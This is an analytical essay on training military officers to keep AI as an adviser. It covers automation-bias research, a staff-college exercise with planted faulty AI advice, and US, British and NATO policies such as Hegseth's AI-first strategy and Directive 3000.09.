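*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, an InterAgency Journal article by Ringquist and Thompson (2026), uses Aristotle to explain why knowing the rule is not enough. Both writers teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School. Their central idea is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well. Aristotle distinguished it from technical skill, which produces things according to fixed rules. A planner can use technical skill to calculate how far a bomb's fragments will fly, but she needs practical wisdom to notice laundry hanging from the windows of the "warehouse" next door and recognize that civilians may live there.

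In Aristotle's account, people acquire virtues by practicing them, so "we become just by doing just acts". An officer gets better at hard cases by working through them, but if she accepts a machine's answers instead, accepting answers becomes a habit and gradually part of her character. Ringquist and Thompson conclude that AI can weaken an officer's judgment even when its recommendations are better than hers, and they call this effect moral deskilling. They also conclude that an officer who routinely ignores a tool that would improve her decisions lacks prudence.

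The argument is made without data and, like the Clausewitzian argument about lost practice, rests on the assumption that accepting advice replaces deliberation. That assumption is fair for recommendations such as "strike now", which already contain the moral choice, but not for road distances supplied by a model.

Ringquist and Thompson also discuss *akrasia*, or weakness of will, as the temptation to take the machine's quick, technically correct answer. In Aristotle, a weak-willed person typically acts against her own better judgment. This describes an officer who thinks a strike is wrong and approves it anyway, but not one who never formed a judgment, whose problem is a missing habit. The first officer had already deliberated well, so more practice in deliberating may not help her much, and she needs practice in saying no instead.

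### What cadets learned from Major Plato

An ethics course that uses AI can also teach the wrong habit. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes "Major Plato", a simulation that officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service used for a semester. A language model puts the cadet in command of a difficult situation. The cadet decides, sees the consequences or hears a counterargument, and then decides again with incomplete information. The simulated subordinates have AI-generated personalities, and some of the help they offer only seems helpful.

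Cadets often worked out what the system seemed to reward. They used words such as "proportionality" and "necessity" where they didn't fit, repeated the instructions back as reasons, and kept choosing safe options that no real unit would have chosen. They sometimes treated machines as a substitute for soldiers with no drawbacks, even when using them put more civilians at risk. The article calls this "simulated virtue", meaning answers that look ethical without the judgment behind them. But some cadets gave fuller reasons as the semester went on, and several referred to the simulation when they explained decisions in later field exercises. The study had no control group and relied on interpreting game records, cadets' explanations and instructors' notes, so either change could have had another cause.

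The AI also usually chose which ethical issues to raise, based on the mission. In a peacekeeping scenario, it might bring up the difference between civilians and fighters, and a cadet could finish the exercise without asking about detainees. In real situations, cadets will have to identify the ethical issues themselves. An instructor could have them write their own list before the AI shows one.

The article gives two explanations for moral decline. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that automation takes away the practice people need. Sigurd Hovd blames institutions, which decide what counts as virtue and reward it. Hovd's explanation seems to fit the phrase-polishing cadets better. Their consciences may have been sound, but they had noticed what earned approval. The article's main remedy, which suits Hovd's explanation, is for instructors to grade the discussion afterward, especially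 the reasons cadets give, and never how closely a cadet's choices match the AI's.

### Ways to practice judging

The simplest exercise is to have students write down their own judgment before they see the AI's. The Defence Horizon article recommends this, and Smith similarly wants students to compare AI answers with their own. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, makes the same point about nuclear regulation, where reviewers who routinely see AI output first gradually start to review differently and find the change hard to notice. Students who have written down a first judgment can at least see how much their view changed.

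Looking for planted errors shows students that they are prone to automation bias too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Officers will probably remember missing a planted error in front of classmates longer than they remember a slide about automation bias.

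Students can also argue against the AI's recommendation, even when they agree with it. A model can supply the opposing case, but in *AI Wingman in the Classroom*, Cooper, a Space Force major and another finalist in the contest, doubts that this is enough, because a model has no conviction or stake in the argument. Cooper would rather have officers face classmates who see the world differently.

In Cooper's classroom, the AI sets challenges and gives quick feedback, the student responds, and the instructor has the final say. Cooper foresaw that students would write to please the AI, much as the Hungarian cadets did. His answer is to have them explain a plan face to face, without the tool, and to have the instructor lead the debate whenever a scenario involves a doubtful moral trade-off.

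Afterward, students can review what influenced their decisions. The Defence Horizon article has them note when and why AI advice changed their minds. The note should also cover the influence of other people, since a student may have ignored the AI and copied the most confident officer.

In all of these exercises, the student receives advice. A teaching card in *Case Studies*, from a British military ethics website, instead puts officers in charge of the system, a role that some colonels but few lieutenants will ever have. In its scenario, a headquarters wants an AI system that would recommend decisions to commanders and free several staff posts. The questions start with what the system is for and end with how to manage its risks in the long term.

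### One class, from start to finish

Suppose 24 staff-college students have 90 minutes to judge a proposed strike. An enemy rocket launcher is hidden in a garage 150 meters from a district hospital. It has fired on a nearby town twice since yesterday. A strike now would probably destroy it but could also bring down the hospital's nearest wing. A drone can watch the garage. The launcher will probably move after dark, but it may fire again before it does.

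The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It also requires feasible precautions, such as choosing another time for the attack. The students already know these rules, and the class is about applying them.

Each student works alone for 20 minutes with nine short documents. Document 2, which is two days old, reports that the hospital has moved all its patients out. Document 7, a message from an aid agency that morning, reports that 60 patients came back overnight. Each student writes down whether to strike now or wait, the main reason for that choice, how many patients are in the hospital, which document shows it, and a confidence level from 0 to 100. The instructor then collects the forms.

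**Reading the recommendation (15 minutes).** Each student receives a page of AI advice. Twelve students, chosen at random, get a faulty version that cites document 2 and recommends striking now because the hospital is empty. The other 12 get a sound version that cites document 7 and recommends waiting. Students may reread the documents before they fill in the same form again and note what, if anything, changed their minds.

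The instructor should write both pages in advance, because a live model might give each student something different. The faulty page should cite a real document. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35 percent when it had one. An outdated source is also a more realistic trap than an invented one, and anyone who opens document 2 will find that it says what the AI claims.

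**Explaining and objecting (25 minutes).** In pairs, students make the best case against the page they received. The instructor then plays a commander and asks several of them, "That launcher could fire in ten minutes, and the system says the hospital is empty. Why are you holding me up?" Each student has one minute to answer. The instructor notes whether the student keeps her objection and, if she drops it, whether she did so because of a new fact or only because the commander raised his voice.

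**Debriefing (30 minutes).** The instructor reveals the two versions, and students trace what influenced them. The record for five of them might look like this:

| Student | First judgment | AI advice | Revised judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Wait, 60 patients | Faulty | Strike, hospital empty | Gave up a correct fact |
| Evans | Strike, hospital empty | Faulty | Strike, hospital empty | Missed document 7, then got false confirmation |
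| Ford | Wait, 60 patients | Faulty | Wait, 60 patients | Caught the error |
| Grant | Strike, hospital empty | Sound | Wait, 60 patients | Used good advice |
| Hughes | Strike, hospital empty | Sound | Strike, hospital empty | Rejected good advice |

Davis and Evans ended with the same wrong answer, but they need different help. Evans has to read more carefully, with or without AI. Davis read carefully but then trusted the page over her own notes. The instructor could not have seen this difference without the first form.

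The table covers only the fact about the patients, which has a right answer. A student who knows that 60 patients are there and still wants to strike has made no factual mistake, and may be thinking of the families in the town. The instructor should grade her reasons. The student should be able to name who would be hurt, what harm the delay would cause, and what would change her mind. If her reasons could apply to any strike, they resemble the Hungarian cadets' stock phrases.

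### Measuring whether the class worked

The school has to track both over-reliance and under-reliance, since it wants fewer students like Davis without getting more like Hughes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how measuring only the share of correct choices can mislead. It tested several ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. With one design, people followed 67.8 percent of the right advice and overrode 43.8 percent of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4 percent of the right advice and overrode 35.4 percent of the wrong advice. People using the second design were more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They still made more correct choices, about 67 percent compared with 62, because most of the advice was right. If only a quarter of it had been right, the same behavior would have lowered the share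 of correct choices from about 50 to 46 percent.

One class is also too small to prove much. Suppose the college gives a new strike problem with faulty advice to 12 students who took the class and 12 who didn't. Seven of the untrained students accept the advice, and four of the trained ones do. If the class had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favor would still occur by chance about one time in five. With 120 students in each group and the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A college that runs the class for every seminar could test that many students in a year.

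Medical researchers already use designs like these. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares two groups of AI-trained doctors, one given wrong advice and the other given error-free advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial, with 72 such doctors, of a prompt meant to make them match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice. A military school would also need to separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of earlier training, as the second design does.

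The follow-up test should leave out the first-judgment form, to show whether students still check the documents when nothing makes them write an answer first. An instructor could put an outdated report in a logistics exercise three months later and see who notices. Courage is the hardest aim to measure, because students know that their instructor is playing the angry commander. A better sign of courage would be whether graduates object to AI recommendations in large exercises, where their real superiors are watching.

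### Do warnings, lessons and forced reflection work?

Making people think at the moment of decision has the best evidence behind it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) made the case for "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick acceptance and push people to analyze, for example by having them write down a judgment before seeing the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong than when they only got an explanation. But the most effective versions were often the ones people found most frustrating. A school can order students to use them anyway, but a busy headquarters will probably switch them off.

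Forced reflection doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three ways of forcing people to reflect failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This is a problem for schools, because students like this most need the help, and they can fill in a reflection form without thinking.

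Explanations also have a mixed record. According to *AI Watchdog*, across five studies with 731 people, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The hospital exercise meets that condition because document 7 takes a minute to read, but an estimate of whether the enemy will counterattack does not meet it.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice does not always produce better decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. A hospital could reasonably choose whichever order is faster, but a school has a further reason to have the student judge first, since it wants her to be able to judge when she graduates.

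Lessons about AI have produced conflicting results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. An experiment it cites, by Aru and others (2025), found that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a model's training rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in a control group. A school should not treat this gain in self-rated literacy as evidence of a change in behavior.

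Knowing the subject helps people resist wrong AI advice, but only somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI was wrong and people saw only its label, trained tutors were also wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for members of the public. When both groups saw the AI's reasoning instead, they did not differ significantly. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets also resisted wrong advice better than the public did, though perhaps not because of their training.

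So far, little evidence shows that any of these effects last. The favorable evidence on forcing functions comes mainly from single decisions made with the prompt on the screen, and the prompt gives no protection once it is removed. If Ringquist and Thompson are right, repetition would turn the prompted behavior into a habit. That is plausible, since pilots and surgeons learn checklists this way, but a school would have to run the delayed test to find out. Early experience may matter most, since people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is a reason to hold the hospital class in the first month of a course.

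### When the conditions are at fault

Ethics training can lead people to blame an officer for a mistake that the system made almost inevitable. Davis had 15 minutes to reconsider. If she had had only 20 seconds, she couldn't have opened document 7, however strong her character.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, traces operators' trust in the Patriot system during the 2003 accidents to decisions the Army had made. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training emphasized rote drills over judgment. The system also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents a human did confirm the target, but their preparation had taught the crews to react quickly and trust the system. On the Navy's similar Aegis system, by contrast, several sailors helped identify each contact, and manuals warned of faulty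 equipment. Yet Aegis was the system aboard the Vincennes, so skeptical training did not prevent a disaster under great stress.

Time, effort and screen design affect how people use advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong AI advice more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) calls brittle and opaque systems "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and recommends that Congress require certification before the military buys them. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) argues that a job that consists only of giving approvals is a design failure, because nobody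 can stay attentive while doing almost nothing.

Commanders also set the pace. Ringquist and Thompson cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza treated AI output as strike recommendations and reviewed them in 20 seconds or less. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. In both accounts, people above the operator made the most important choice.

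A school can test this objection in the hospital class by giving half the students two minutes with the AI's page instead of 15. If far more of that half accept the false statement, the problem is the time limit, and the instructor should say so in the debrief.

The best answer to the objection is to train the organization along with the officer. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made five proposals:

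- Commanders decide when, where and for what a unit may use an AI system, and withdraw it when conditions change.
- Operators train on a system's limits and qualify to use it, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations.
- Whole units certify regularly, and share performance data with outside testers and analysts.
- Each unit has a Responsible AI officer, much like a safety officer, who teaches others and passes on reports of problems.
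- These officers record incidents in a central database that others can search, and the military considers publishing some of them.

The first proposal rightly makes commanders responsible for the 20-second problem. If a unit has no time to check a recommendation, its commander has to decide whether to use the system at all, and answer for that decision. Certifying units also matters, because a well-trained captain can't do much in a headquarters that punishes delay.

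Incident records can show whether a mistake comes from a careless officer or a badly designed screen. If one officer in forty mistakes an old hospital report for a current one, that officer needs more practice. If fifteen do, the screen should show the report's date in large type. Without records, each of the fifteen mistakes looks like one officer's failure.

The proposals answer only part of the objection. Probasco and colleagues deliberately limited them to people and organizations, so they don't fix a badly designed system. ARI's certification before purchase would help with that. A commander who sets an unreasonable pace may also prepare the unit for certification, so the outside testers need to watch the unit work at that pace. People also won't report mistakes if they expect reporting to ruin them, as cadets raised under a strict honor code may.

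Britain has tried something close to the fourth proposal. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each of the ministry's component organizations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. But these are senior leaders, and CSET wants someone in the unit whom a lieutenant with concerns could reach quickly.

Schools can teach the habit of reporting before a database exists. At the end of the hospital class, Davis could write up the false statement as an incident, recording which version of the advice she received, how much time she had, the citation that convinced her and anything the "commander" said to hurry her. The next instructor could then use her report to decide what to change in the exercise.

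## Do wider military policies support an advisory role for AI?

Graduates who have learned to question AI recommendations and report bad ones go on to work in headquarters where the schools don't set the rules. American policy at that level mostly pushes units to use more AI and adopt it sooner. None of the policies described here orders officers to obey AI, but only the weapons policy explains in much detail how they should control it.

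### An "AI-first" force

In a six-page strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth committed the Department of War to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Units are supposed to rebuild their procedures the way they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to existing work.

Someone who rebuilt the Army's seven-step planning process on this principle could cut the commander's early approvals because they slow an AI agent down. They could also keep the approvals to catch what the agent leaves out, and might add one for the list of rejected plans. The memo gives no guidance on which to prefer. It never mentions human judgment, and its section on talent covers hiring technical staff, not teaching users to check AI output.

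Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning those set by the department and not by Congress. His list of barriers includes rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing, many of which should probably go, but it also includes testing and certification. An officer who can't check a bridge's load limit herself depends on somebody having tested the software that supplies it. If the board waives the test, someone should at least tell her, but the memo doesn't require that.

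The most quoted line in the memo is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling commanders to accept systems that sometimes pursue the wrong goal, which would give officers more reason to check the advice. But he may have meant agreement among the department's many offices, since he made the remark in a paragraph about measuring how quickly projects move. In that case, he was making an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy. He offered no estimate of either risk, so the line is a statement of priorities and can't be used to decide how much checking is worth the delay.

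### What the strategy measures

The less dramatic parts of the strategy are the most likely to affect a staff officer. One requires the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Newer models are usually better, but frequent replacement makes it harder for officers to learn where a model tends to go wrong. Suppose a tool gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, and an officer checks ten answers a day. After 20 working days, or about a month, she will have seen about ten mistakes. By then the department may have replaced the model with one that makes fewer mistakes but in different places. The department should still release the better model. It could include a page on what changed and rerun a short exercise with planted errors, both of which would take little effort.

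The same office must track how quickly projects deploy AI, how long operations take with it, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. Future funding depends mainly on the usage and mission figures. No one is required to count how often users catch or miss a wrong recommendation.

Two headquarters might each receive 40 AI recommendations a day, four of them wrong. One spends two minutes on each and approves them all, while the other spends 12 minutes on each and rejects three of the wrong ones. They score the same on usage, and the first looks six times better on time (80 minutes a day against 480). The second would look better on mission impact only if someone worked out what the three rejected recommendations would have caused, which is hard because they were never carried out. Counting the errors caught would fix much of this problem.

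Hegseth also ordered a budget review of exercises and experiments that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. Taken literally, this puts at risk exercises in which a staff plans with paper maps because its network is down. A planner could start such an exercise with AI and remove the AI halfway through. The staff would then practice working both with and without it, and the exercise should still meet the review's standard. It would be better for the reviewers to exempt fallback training.

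New contracts for AI services must also allow "any lawful use", and the department is to avoid models whose makers restrict lawful military applications. A company therefore can't insist that its model only advise, so the department has to write that rule itself if it wants the limit.

Marine Corps guidance discourages commands from banning generative AI, much as the Corps' university makes professors justify restrictions. This is partly sensible, since Marines who can't use an approved tool may well use an unapproved one on their phones. The guidance also doesn't forbid bans, so a commander can presumably still prohibit using a chatbot to estimate civilian casualties while allowing it for the weekly maintenance report. But a cautious commander may take the guidance to mean that they will have to justify any limit, but not a decision to leave the tool available.

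### The case for speed

Supporters of fast adoption see AI as a race that the United States could lose. Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version gives up an advantage anyone can buy. He also wants operators to try new tools in the field and report back "within days not years", because he thinks they will learn more from early failures than from long preparation. The case for field trials has some merit, since laboratory tests of a planning tool cover only the situations its testers thought of, and soldiers using it in the field will soon find others.

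Commanders have a separate reason to want speed. In the U.S. Naval War College's *Naval War College Students and Faculty Discuss Uses, Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the college's president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, said that AI's battlefield awareness and fast calculations let commanders "move faster and more decisively". He expects the forces that master AI to be the most successful in future wars. The value of speed is hard to dispute for a ship under missile attack, because the crew may have less than a minute to act and even a perfect answer would be useless after that.

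Hegseth's strategy is mostly about adopting tools quickly, while Walker's point is about making decisions quickly. An army could do either without the other. For example, it could install a new model in 30 days and still give its staff an hour to check every plan the model produces.

A staff can also decide faster and still have time for judgment. Suppose an enemy staff needs six hours to react to a river crossing, and AI cuts the division's own planning time from six hours to two. If the division spends one of the saved hours checking the plan, it is still three hours ahead. Skipping the check makes sense only if the fourth hour of lead is worth more than what the check would find. That will sometimes be true, for example when the launcher in the garage is about to move. It probably isn't true for most of a division staff's work, and the strategy doesn't separate the two cases.

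### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The best-known American rule that leaves judgment to people is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This rule is looser than people often assume. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A commander can exercise the required judgment when deciding to activate the weapon in a particular area for a particular time, so the directive does not require a human in the loop for each shot. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so the rule can cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts tanks for two hours.

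The requirements that accompany that phrase are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, which must show what the weapon is doing and give clear steps for switching it on and off. Operators and commanders need training in what the weapon can't do. Most autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

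| System | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A drone that selects and attacks its own targets | Yes, normally with both senior reviews |
| A missile that homes in on a target an operator selected | Yes, usually without the senior reviews |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision | Yes, without the senior reviews |
| Software that attacks a computer network | No |
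| A program that ranks targets for a staff to approve | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon |
| A chatbot or agent that recommends a river crossing | No |

The last two rows cover the AI that most staff college graduates will encounter. A program that narrows 300 possible targets to ten may affect who is killed more than the missile does, yet the directive's requirements for testing, clear controls and training apply fully to the missile and may not apply to the program at all. This distinction made more sense in 2012, when software couldn't draft a whole plan.

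The White House ordered an update in a 2026 national security memorandum on AI. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement by Rocco from the advocacy group ARI, lists the memorandum's other requests, including an AI test range, standard methods for testing national security systems, quicker purchasing of models from several companies and an "AI for National Security Curriculum". ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the memorandum as a way to adopt AI while keeping its military use within "the chain of command". A week earlier, Vice President JD Vance had spoken at the Air Force Academy about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons.

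The order to update the directive could make it stricter or looser. The test range and the curriculum suggest more checking, while faster purchasing suggests less, or at least leaves less time for it. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days.

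Under the January strategy, the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own rule, so a literal reading could extend that power to parts of it. Hegseth probably did not intend a monthly meeting about procurement delays to settle questions about autonomous weapons. The new version of the directive could remove the doubt by stating that only the secretary or deputy secretary can waive its requirements. Neither the board nor the directive can waive the law of armed conflict, which requires commanders to take feasible precautions whatever the software recommends.

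### Britain and NATO

Britain's rule covers much more of a staff officer's work because it applies to AI across defense, including planning assistants as well as weapons. The Ministry of Defence published the rule in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. (A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, sets rules for the whole ministry.) Teams must consider ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and riskier systems need approval from more senior people.

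JSP 936 implements five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, on human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. The principle on understanding gives the most support to an advisory role, because it requires that the people concerned appropriately understand a system's outputs and that designers build in ways for them to do so. If a British major's planning tool recommends the northern bridge and can't show where the 70-ton limit came from, she can object that the tool doesn't meet her ministry's policy, whereas an American major with the same tool can only say that she doesn't trust it.

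NATO allies agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to more than weapons. Allies are to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That wording on judgment and care closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, so the United States and its allies differ less in their stated values than in how they have built on them since.

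The NATO principles are also short and general. They don't specify who on a staff must trace a figure to its source, or how much time they get to do it. Each ally has to turn the principles into procedures, and Britain has gone further in writing than most. But a British headquarters with 20 minutes to plan will probably skip the same checks as an American one, and a commander can satisfy "appropriately understand" by asking one question and accepting the answer.

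The allied rules could still help American officers who serve on multinational staffs, as many war-college graduates do. Suppose an American colonel at a NATO headquarters wants to see the reports behind an AI estimate that the enemy won't counterattack. He can point out that the United States and its allies have all agreed to traceability, which makes it more comfortable to ask than if he seemed to be the only officer slowing things down.

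### The order on military education

The newest policy is an overhaul of the staff and war colleges, which Hegseth announced at the Naval War College on 9 November 2026 in a memo with 33 directives. Parry (2026), in *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms*, reported that the memo is titled *Reforming Professional Military Education to Forge Warfighters and Secure Victory* and that Hegseth blamed "academic drift" for pulling the colleges away from preparing officers to win wars.

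*Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that Hegseth said the directives would take effect immediately. However, the colleges have 180 days, until early May 2027, to develop the end-of-course wargames or examinations. The new assessments and grading policies are due in the 2027–28 academic year. Senior officials will review progress at least every 60 days.

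Accounts of the order differ on AI. The official summary carried by Newsroom America doesn't mention it. Parry listed it among the subjects the colleges are to teach more. A Chinese news report, *美防长宣布军事教育改革 拥抱21世纪战争工具* (2026), described the final wargames as AI-assisted and said that they, along with high-pressure decision scenarios and exams, would replace long theses as the main assessment. *Hegseth’s War on Thinking* (2026), by Resistance Kitty, an anonymous and openly hostile commentator who worked from a transcript of the speech, said only that the games would be "technology assisted". It therefore seems clear that students will learn more about AI, but much less clear whether they will be able to use it in the final wargames.

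Demoting the thesis matters either way. A student writing a thesis has weeks to notice that her first idea was wrong, but only minutes in a game. Resistance Kitty fairly points out that exercises and research test different abilities, and that a quick, confident answer isn't necessarily a good one. An officer who has only used AI advice under time pressure may not learn how to check it carefully. But real headquarters also work under time pressure, and students can now have a model write much of a thesis. Hegseth also called for adversarial oral examinations, which should help.

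Parry reported that the colleges must strengthen teaching on constitutional principles, civil-military relations and the legal responsibilities of commissioned officers. This directive does not concern technology, but it may be the most helpful one for keeping AI in an advisory role, because officers who know exactly what they are responsible for are more likely to check AI's advice.

The changes to the faculty could either support or weaken an advisory role for AI. Newly hired civilian professors will get renewable three-year contracts with no prospect of tenure, and renewal will depend on their teaching and their national security research. Hegseth had already stopped tenure appointments for civilians at the service academies in September, arguing that tenure can contribute to "academic stagnation" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth halts tenure appointments for civilian faculty at military academies*).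 A professor whose contract is up for renewal may hesitate to ban AI from an assignment while the department is promoting an AI-first force. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a dean could prevent it by counting well-justified restrictions as good teaching.

The colleges will also gain "Warfighter Chairs", posts for colonels, lieutenant colonels and their naval equivalents who have recently commanded units on operations. Students will remember any experiences with AI that these officers describe, such as a targeting tool recommending the wrong building or six months of excellent advice. The good experiences may be more common.

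Part of the argument over the order concerns what the colleges are for. A Pentagon memo from March 2026, *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges* (2026), called for them to produce "critical and reflective thinkers" who can work at the strategic level. Pollock (2026), in *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators*, objected that the November reforms miss this purpose, which Pollock described as learning to deter conflict and to turn military power into lasting political advantage. Operators and strategists need different things from AI. A model can test in seconds whether a division has enough fuel to reach a river, but its answer on whether crossing the river will make the next war less likely is very hard to check, and an officer who has not practiced on such questions will be tempted to accept whatever answer it gives.

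### When wargames affect promotion

Officers take more notice of promotion criteria than of most policy memos. The Navy is starting a pilot at Newport that uses difficult wargames to help judge whether eligible officers are fit for promotion to admiral. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers*, the results will add to existing evidence, such as fitness reports and command experience, rather than replace it.

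Scoring will matter a great deal if these games include AI. If the evaluators plant two bad recommendations among 20 and score each captain partly on the speed of decisions, a captain who accepts all 20 in an hour may outscore one who takes two hours and catches both errors, especially if the bad recommendations happen to do little damage in that game. Ambitious commanders across the fleet would hear about the result and could conclude that speed matters more than checking. A separate mark for handling wrong advice, with a penalty for rejecting right advice, would encourage them to check carefully, and that lesson would probably reach more officers than any ethics course.

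### An office with seven empty chairs

Rules on responsible use also need people to carry them out, and the Pentagon has been slow to hire those people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. In October, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026.

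The staffing figure of three was eight months old when it was published, and the office may have hired since. Three people can't visit many headquarters or follow up many reports of bad advice, though they can write a good policy, and much of the work of using AI responsibly belongs in units anyway. If the office received 20 incident reports a week and each took one person a day to investigate, three people working on nothing else five days a week would fall another five reports behind every week. The Georgetown proposal for a central incident database would need more staff than this, and so would any serious attempt to find out whether units use AI as an adviser.

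The vacancies also look bad given the January strategy, which set 30-day deadlines for several tasks and required monthly reports on the speed of adoption. An organization that wants both fast adoption and careful use would normally assign staff to both.

### What a graduate can rely on

Suppose the major from the staff college now plans for a real division. At 4 p.m. an AI agent recommends crossing the northern bridge, and the commander wants a briefing at 4:40. The major doubts the bridge's load limit and would like to ask the engineers, but they usually take an hour to answer.

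She has the authority to object, because the January strategy gives AI no power of command and calls the planning side of its main agent project "decision support". The commander still chooses the plan and answers for it. She breaks no rule by saying at the briefing that nobody has confirmed the bridge, and any sensible general will want to know that.

She has fewer rules to cite. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply, because the agent isn't a weapon. The strategy's measures favor the staff that briefs on time. If she were British, she could cite JSP 936, and on a NATO staff she could cite the principle on traceability, but neither would get her a faster answer from the engineers.

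She lacks time most of all, and no policy described here guarantees her any. The agent may have saved the division four hours, but the commander decides whether the staff can spend one of them checking its work. The strategy doesn't forbid a commander from filling the saved time with a second operation, and doing so would probably improve the unit's figures.

So whether she can treat the agent as an adviser depends mostly on the person she works for. A division commander could fix much of the problem with a short standing order, without the Pentagon's permission. The order could require a named officer to trace each figure that could stop the operation to a source other than the AI before the plan comes to a briefing. The staff could skip this only if the commander agreed to it aloud, and the briefing would have to list any figures still unchecked. At 4:40 the major would then say that the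 bridge limit is unconfirmed, and the general could wait for the engineers, send a scout, or accept the risk knowingly. But division commanders usually move on after about two years, and the next one can cancel the order.
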